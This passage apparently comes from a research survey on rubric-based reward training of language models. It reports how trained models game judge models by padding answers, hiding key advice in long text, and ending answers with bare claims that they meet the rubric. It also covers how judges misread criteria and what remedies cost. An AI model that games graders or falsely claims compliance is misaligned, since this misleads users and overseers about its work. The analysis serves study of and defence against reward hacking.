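One study trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on 12,519 medical prompts and 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each subject, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the answers but had no influence on training. On individual criteria, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority 83% of the time in medicine and 76% in science, while the strong judge agreed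 92% of the time in both.

The run with the strong medical judge is the best test of what the rubrics omit, because that judge made relatively few mistakes. When the panel's models compared answers using the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When they compared the same answers without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. They also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on general qualities:

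| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues trace the departure to an imbalance in the criteria. They classified 12,956 criteria from 500 rubrics and found that 90.2% of the weight is for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and only 8.6% is for avoiding errors or other unwanted content. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

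The rubric-free judges weren't entirely neutral, however. They were instructed to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer, and the correctness scale counted false claims without adjusting for length. Answers that met more of the "contains" criteria had more false claims, but the share of claims that were false was no higher. Some of the fall in correctness may therefore reflect longer answers rather than less careful ones, though a patient may still be worse off with five false claims than with two.

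HealthBench's physician-written rubrics are more balanced, with 76.1% of the weight on content that should be present. On HealthBench prompts, the trained model's overall rating fell by 0.24 points, from 4.64 to 4.41, compared with 1.02 on the other medical prompts. This fits the explanation, but the prompts also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rubrics.

### Adding up the criteria

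*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes more of the problem to the weighted sum. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter medical model and scored it on two sets of criteria. On HealthBench's prompt-specific rubrics, which are similar to the ones used in training, its score rose from 26.6 to 32.1. On separate physician-written criteria, which assess whether the answer makes the right decision for the particular user, its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model produced almost 11,000 characters and failed both physician criteria, one of which required that the advice to seek care not be buried in a long text.

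The researchers had also edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases to see how the reward changed. Naming an extra relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as rewording an answer changes it. An answer that loses its key advice and gains a passing mention therefore scores higher. If a developer used the same sum to label pairs, that answer would be labelled as preferred.

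To test the effect of summing the criteria, they kept the wording the same and gave credit only when an answer met a whole group of criteria. This raised the score on the physician criteria from 26.0 to 34.9. Having the judge give one overall score for the whole list raised it to 36.7. Limiting answer length during training made answers 42% shorter but raised the score only to 27.1, so length alone doesn't explain the loss.

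Changing how the criteria combine recovered 9 to 11 of the 28 points lost. This supports the researchers' explanation but leaves most of the loss unexplained, and omissions from the rubric could account for much of the rest. The effect depends on the subject. In science, regrouping the same criteria recovered at most 3.2 points. In writing, two judge models that weren't given a rubric almost always preferred the model trained with the ordinary sum.

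### How judges misread criteria

Even a complete rubric has to be applied correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited a criterion and all three panel models rejected it. They used other language models to describe and sort the mistakes, which fell into three kinds. The examples here are invented but use criteria from the medical rubrics discussed earlier.

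| Misreading | Share of cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | Credits "factor replacement with a specific dose" when the answer gives no dose |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | Credits a warning about correcting acidity too fast because the answer recommends a low dose |
| Accepting something merely related | 29.4% | Credits "tryptophan becomes serotonin and then melatonin" when the answer mentions only that tryptophan aids sleep |

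The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of mistake types was nearly the same. Both judges already had instructions to fail a criterion if any part of it was missing, so splitting compound criteria is likely to work better than repeating the instruction, at least for the first kind of mistake.

The panel can also be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues compared each model's verdicts with those of medical and science experts on about 3,200 judgments per subject. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match, the panel models scored 79.4 to 81.3, and the strong training judge scored 80.1 and 80.2 in the two subjects. The weak judge scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. The strong judge therefore matches the experts about as well as the panel models do, so some of its apparent mistakes may be the panel's.

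### Developers and judge models disagree about code

Judge models can also weigh criteria differently from the people who use the answers. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 judges with developers' choices between two pieces of AI-written code. About 500 choices came from each of three settings: automatic completion while typing, programming questions in a chat, and requested edits to existing code.

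The best judge in each setting matched developers on 68% of completions, 67% of chat answers and 56% of edits, where guessing would give 50%. These figures leave out pairs where the judge's choice depended on the order of the answers. Human annotators' majority choice matched the original developer's in 83%, 70% and 67% of cases, but on only 30 examples per setting, so people also found edits hard to predict. Judges trained for evaluation did no better overall than general-purpose models.

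Mittal and colleagues found eight criteria on which judges and developers placed significantly different weight. In chats, judges favoured longer explanations of the code, while developers favoured shorter ones and cared more about details specific to their problem. In completions, judges gave more weight than developers did to whether the code does what the context calls for, and less to whether it is explicit and clear. For example, a developer needed a function that counts, for each day, how many previous days in a row had a stock price no higher than that day's. One completion set the value for the first day explicitly, and the other left it to the main loop. The developer chose the explicit version, but of the eight judges with a consistent choice, five preferred the other.

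If one of these judges labelled preference pairs, the training data would reflect how it weighs the criteria against each other, even if it never misread one. The developers' choices aren't a complete standard either, because someone choosing between two completions may not notice a bug until later.

### Answers that claim to meet the rubric

A judge may also accept an answer's own claim that it meets the requirements. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* reports this for the model trained by GRPO on rewards from Rubric-ARM, the side-by-side judging system whose training lowered the constraint scores. Of that model's 541 answers on IFEval, 133 ended with a summary or self-assessment, and 56 of those included an explicit claim of compliance. The untrained model's counts were 10 and 1.

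In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found the habit on a much larger scale in science. They trained a small model to imitate answers that a larger model had written while seeing the rubric, then trained it further with rubric scores as rewards. By step 600, a search for key phrases flagged 75.2% of its answers for mentioning the rubric or praising their own correctness, structure or length. When the same judge regraded the flagged answers with an instruction to give no credit for bare claims, the model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

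In one example, the task was to derive a probability distribution from physics. The model described a derivation, wrote that its answer was at least 7,000 words long, and ended by stating that it met the rubric criteria. The judge gave this answer full marks, but gave 0.648 to another model's answer that contained actual formulas.

Before reward training, the second model wrote its own answers instead of copying finished ones, and the larger model, which could see the rubric, supplied better probabilities for each next word. After the same reward training, the phrase search flagged only 1.7% of its answers, and regrading barely changed its score. Wang, Shi and colleagues suggest that the larger model's answers contained some claims of compliance, which the first model copied and the rewards then reinforced. This is plausible because the larger model was told to maximise the rubric score,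 though it was also told not to mention the rubric. Removing the instruction to maximise didn't solve the problem, since in a separate run without it the model learned to write outlines that earned credit for content they didn't contain.

Rubric-derived pairs could also teach a model to claim that its answers meet the criteria. If a judge accepts such a claim, the answer containing it can win its pair, and DPO will then make similar claims more probable.

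### How training enlarges the errors

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how judging errors grew by checking the model every 25 training steps. At each check, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous check and calculated the share, weighted by points, that all three panel models rejected.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
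| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Larger models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed much the same rise in medicine with the weak judge.

The share of new credits that are wrong can rise without the model producing more errors. Suppose 39 of 100 new credits are wrong. If the genuine gains later fall from 61 to 21 and the wrong credits stay at 39, the share rises from 39% to 65%. But the weak judge's scores kept rising while the panel's levelled off, so the model was probably learning to exploit the judge. The model's HealthBench score, from a separate judge, also peaked at 29.3% at step 200 and fell to 27.7% by step 450. When the strong judge was used in training, the score reached about 32% and stayed there. The researchers ran each combination only once.

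Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) saw a similar split with a different model in *Rubric Dropout*. GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge, graded the trained model's answers to HealthBench's hardest questions every 20 steps. The score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%. In science, the score from the stronger judge fell by about 22 points from its peak. A constant difference in strictness between the judges couldn't produce opposite trends.

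In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied a known error by adding a 0.5 bonus to the reward whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as certain words or self-praise. They also kept a separate score without the bonus. The model began to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs. On instruction-following tasks, it began doing so at step 116 for particular words, step 301 for a fixed format and step 478 for self-praise.

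The order matches how often each feature accompanied good answers early in training. The odds that a successful answer had the feature, divided by the odds for an unsuccessful one, were 1.09 for the words, 0.86 for the format and 0.53 for self-praise. Similarly, length gained weight in the invented pairs because it usually accompanied winning. Six runs are too few to establish this pattern firmly, but the damage from the self-praise bonus was clearer. The model trained with that bonus scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 without a bonus and 42.8 before training.

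### Which findings carry over to preference pairs

These training experiments mostly used direct rewards, so their figures don't apply directly to preference pairs. The errors in the scores should still carry over, because a developer would use the same rubrics and judges to label pairs, and so should the emphasis on what an answer contains. Mahmoud and colleagues found that, as training progressed, an answer's length correlated with its score on the "contains" criteria for the same prompt (0.53), but not with its score on the criteria about avoiding faults. If sampled answers to a prompt follow the same pattern, longer ones will tend to win, which gives the model the shortcut shown in the invented table.

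Comparing answers in pairs gives some protection against a judge's misreadings. If the judge wrongly thinks both answers state a dose, the errors cancel and don't affect the label.

The growth from 39% to 65% is less likely to occur with a fixed set of pairs, as the contrast between GRPO and DPO with Rubric-ARM suggested. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* describes judging errors as noise when answers are fixed but as an incentive in online training. This slightly understates the problem with fixed answers, because a judge that always favours the same mistake introduces bias into the labels rather than random noise. Building new pairs in rounds would let the model exploit new mistakes by the judge, so the growth could return.

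### Measuring the gap

If a developer has kept the criterion verdicts, a regression can estimate how much weight the trained model gives each criterion:

$$R_A - R_B = \sum_i b_i\,(v_{A,i} - v_{B,i}) + c\,(\ell_A - \ell_B) + e$$

$R_A$ and $R_B$ are the learned rewards for two answers to the same prompt. For a DPO model, these are $\beta$ times the change in each answer's log-probability since DPO training began. The verdicts $v$ are 1 or 0, $\ell$ is length in hundreds of words, and $e$ is what the other terms don't explain. The estimates $b_i$ should be in the same proportions as the rubric's weights, and $c$ should be close to zero. If $b$ is 0.6 for correctness and $c$ is 0.5, an extra 120 words makes up for a false statement.

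Mittal and colleagues used a version of this method, using logistic regression because their data were choices, not rewards. They fitted one model to the developers' choices and one to each judge's, then compared the weights. They caution that such a formula misses interactions between criteria, so it would describe a gate poorly. Criteria that usually occur together are also hard to separate, and random errors in the verdicts tend to make the estimated weights too small. With task-specific rubrics, the developer first has to group the criteria into types, such as facts, warnings and style.

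A simpler check is to select new pairs whose answers are about equally long and measure how often the model still prefers the answer with the higher rubric score. If the model agrees with the rubric on 85% of all pairs but only 60% of the matched ones, much of its apparent skill may come from length. The matched pairs may also be harder, so the gap between the two answers' rubric scores should be similar in both groups. Length may explain much of a result even when experts judge, as it did for the lawyers in *JudgmentBench*. A length limit also removed much of the PsyCoPref model's lead.

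Testing criteria one at a time gives stronger evidence about the cause. The developer takes answers to unseen prompts, makes one edit to each, of the kind Nagl recommends for testing graders, and checks how the learned reward changes. It is difficult to change only one thing, since deleting a warning, for example, also shortens the answer.

None of these checks can find a quality that nobody thought to list. To find one, experts have to compare answers without seeing the rubric and explain their choices. Judge models are a doubtful substitute because they can disagree widely. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, one rubric-free judge preferred the untrained science model in 1.2% of comparisons and another preferred it in 90.3%.

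### Remedies and their costs

| Problem | Remedy | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Length or format predicts the winner | Add pairs in which only that feature differs, labelled as ties or with the padded answer as the loser | Needs new pairs for every feature |
| The rubric omits a fault | Add a criterion with negative points | Somebody has to foresee the fault |
| Minor points make up for a serious failure | Give credit only when a group of criteria holds together | Partial improvements earn nothing, so more answers tie |
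| The judge misreads criteria | Use a stronger judge | Can cost about 20 times as much |
| The judge accepts bare claims | Require it to quote the passage that meets the criterion | Longer judgments, and a program has to check the quotations |
| The judge miscounts or misreads a value | Extract the value and check it with a program | Works only for exact requirements |
| Training continues too long | Stop when a second judge's score peaks | Repeated grading by an expensive model |

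*Selective Tie Learning* (2026) reduces the work of adding ties by choosing those with the most influence on the unwanted feature. Correcting only for length can do harm. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that training may shift to another feature that accompanies quality. It also cites a study of two corrections, balancing the data by length and separating length from quality inside the reward model. Both lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer.

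In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, grouping criteria and adding conditions that cancel a group's credit raised the medical score on physician criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1. Rewriting criteria after finding bad answers that exploit them, as in *PReMISE*, can close only the loopholes that have been found.

Yang, Guo and colleagues tried a method that uses fewer resources to limit the effects of long training. At each step they left out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria, using the same subset for every answer to a prompt, so that the model couldn't rely on any one criterion. Late in training, the model trained with 50% left out scored 30.1% on the hard medical questions, compared with 28.2% for ordinary training, and 57.4% in science, compared with 50.4%. Peak scores hardly changed, and the method slowed the decline after the peak but didn't prevent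 it.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal for when to stop training that needs no second judge. They periodically had the model write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then measured how much less probable those answers were without the rubric. This difference correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97, and in all four runs it gave a stopping point within 100 steps of that score's peak. The signal could miss a fault that the rubric omits, because it treats answers written to satisfy the rubric as the target.
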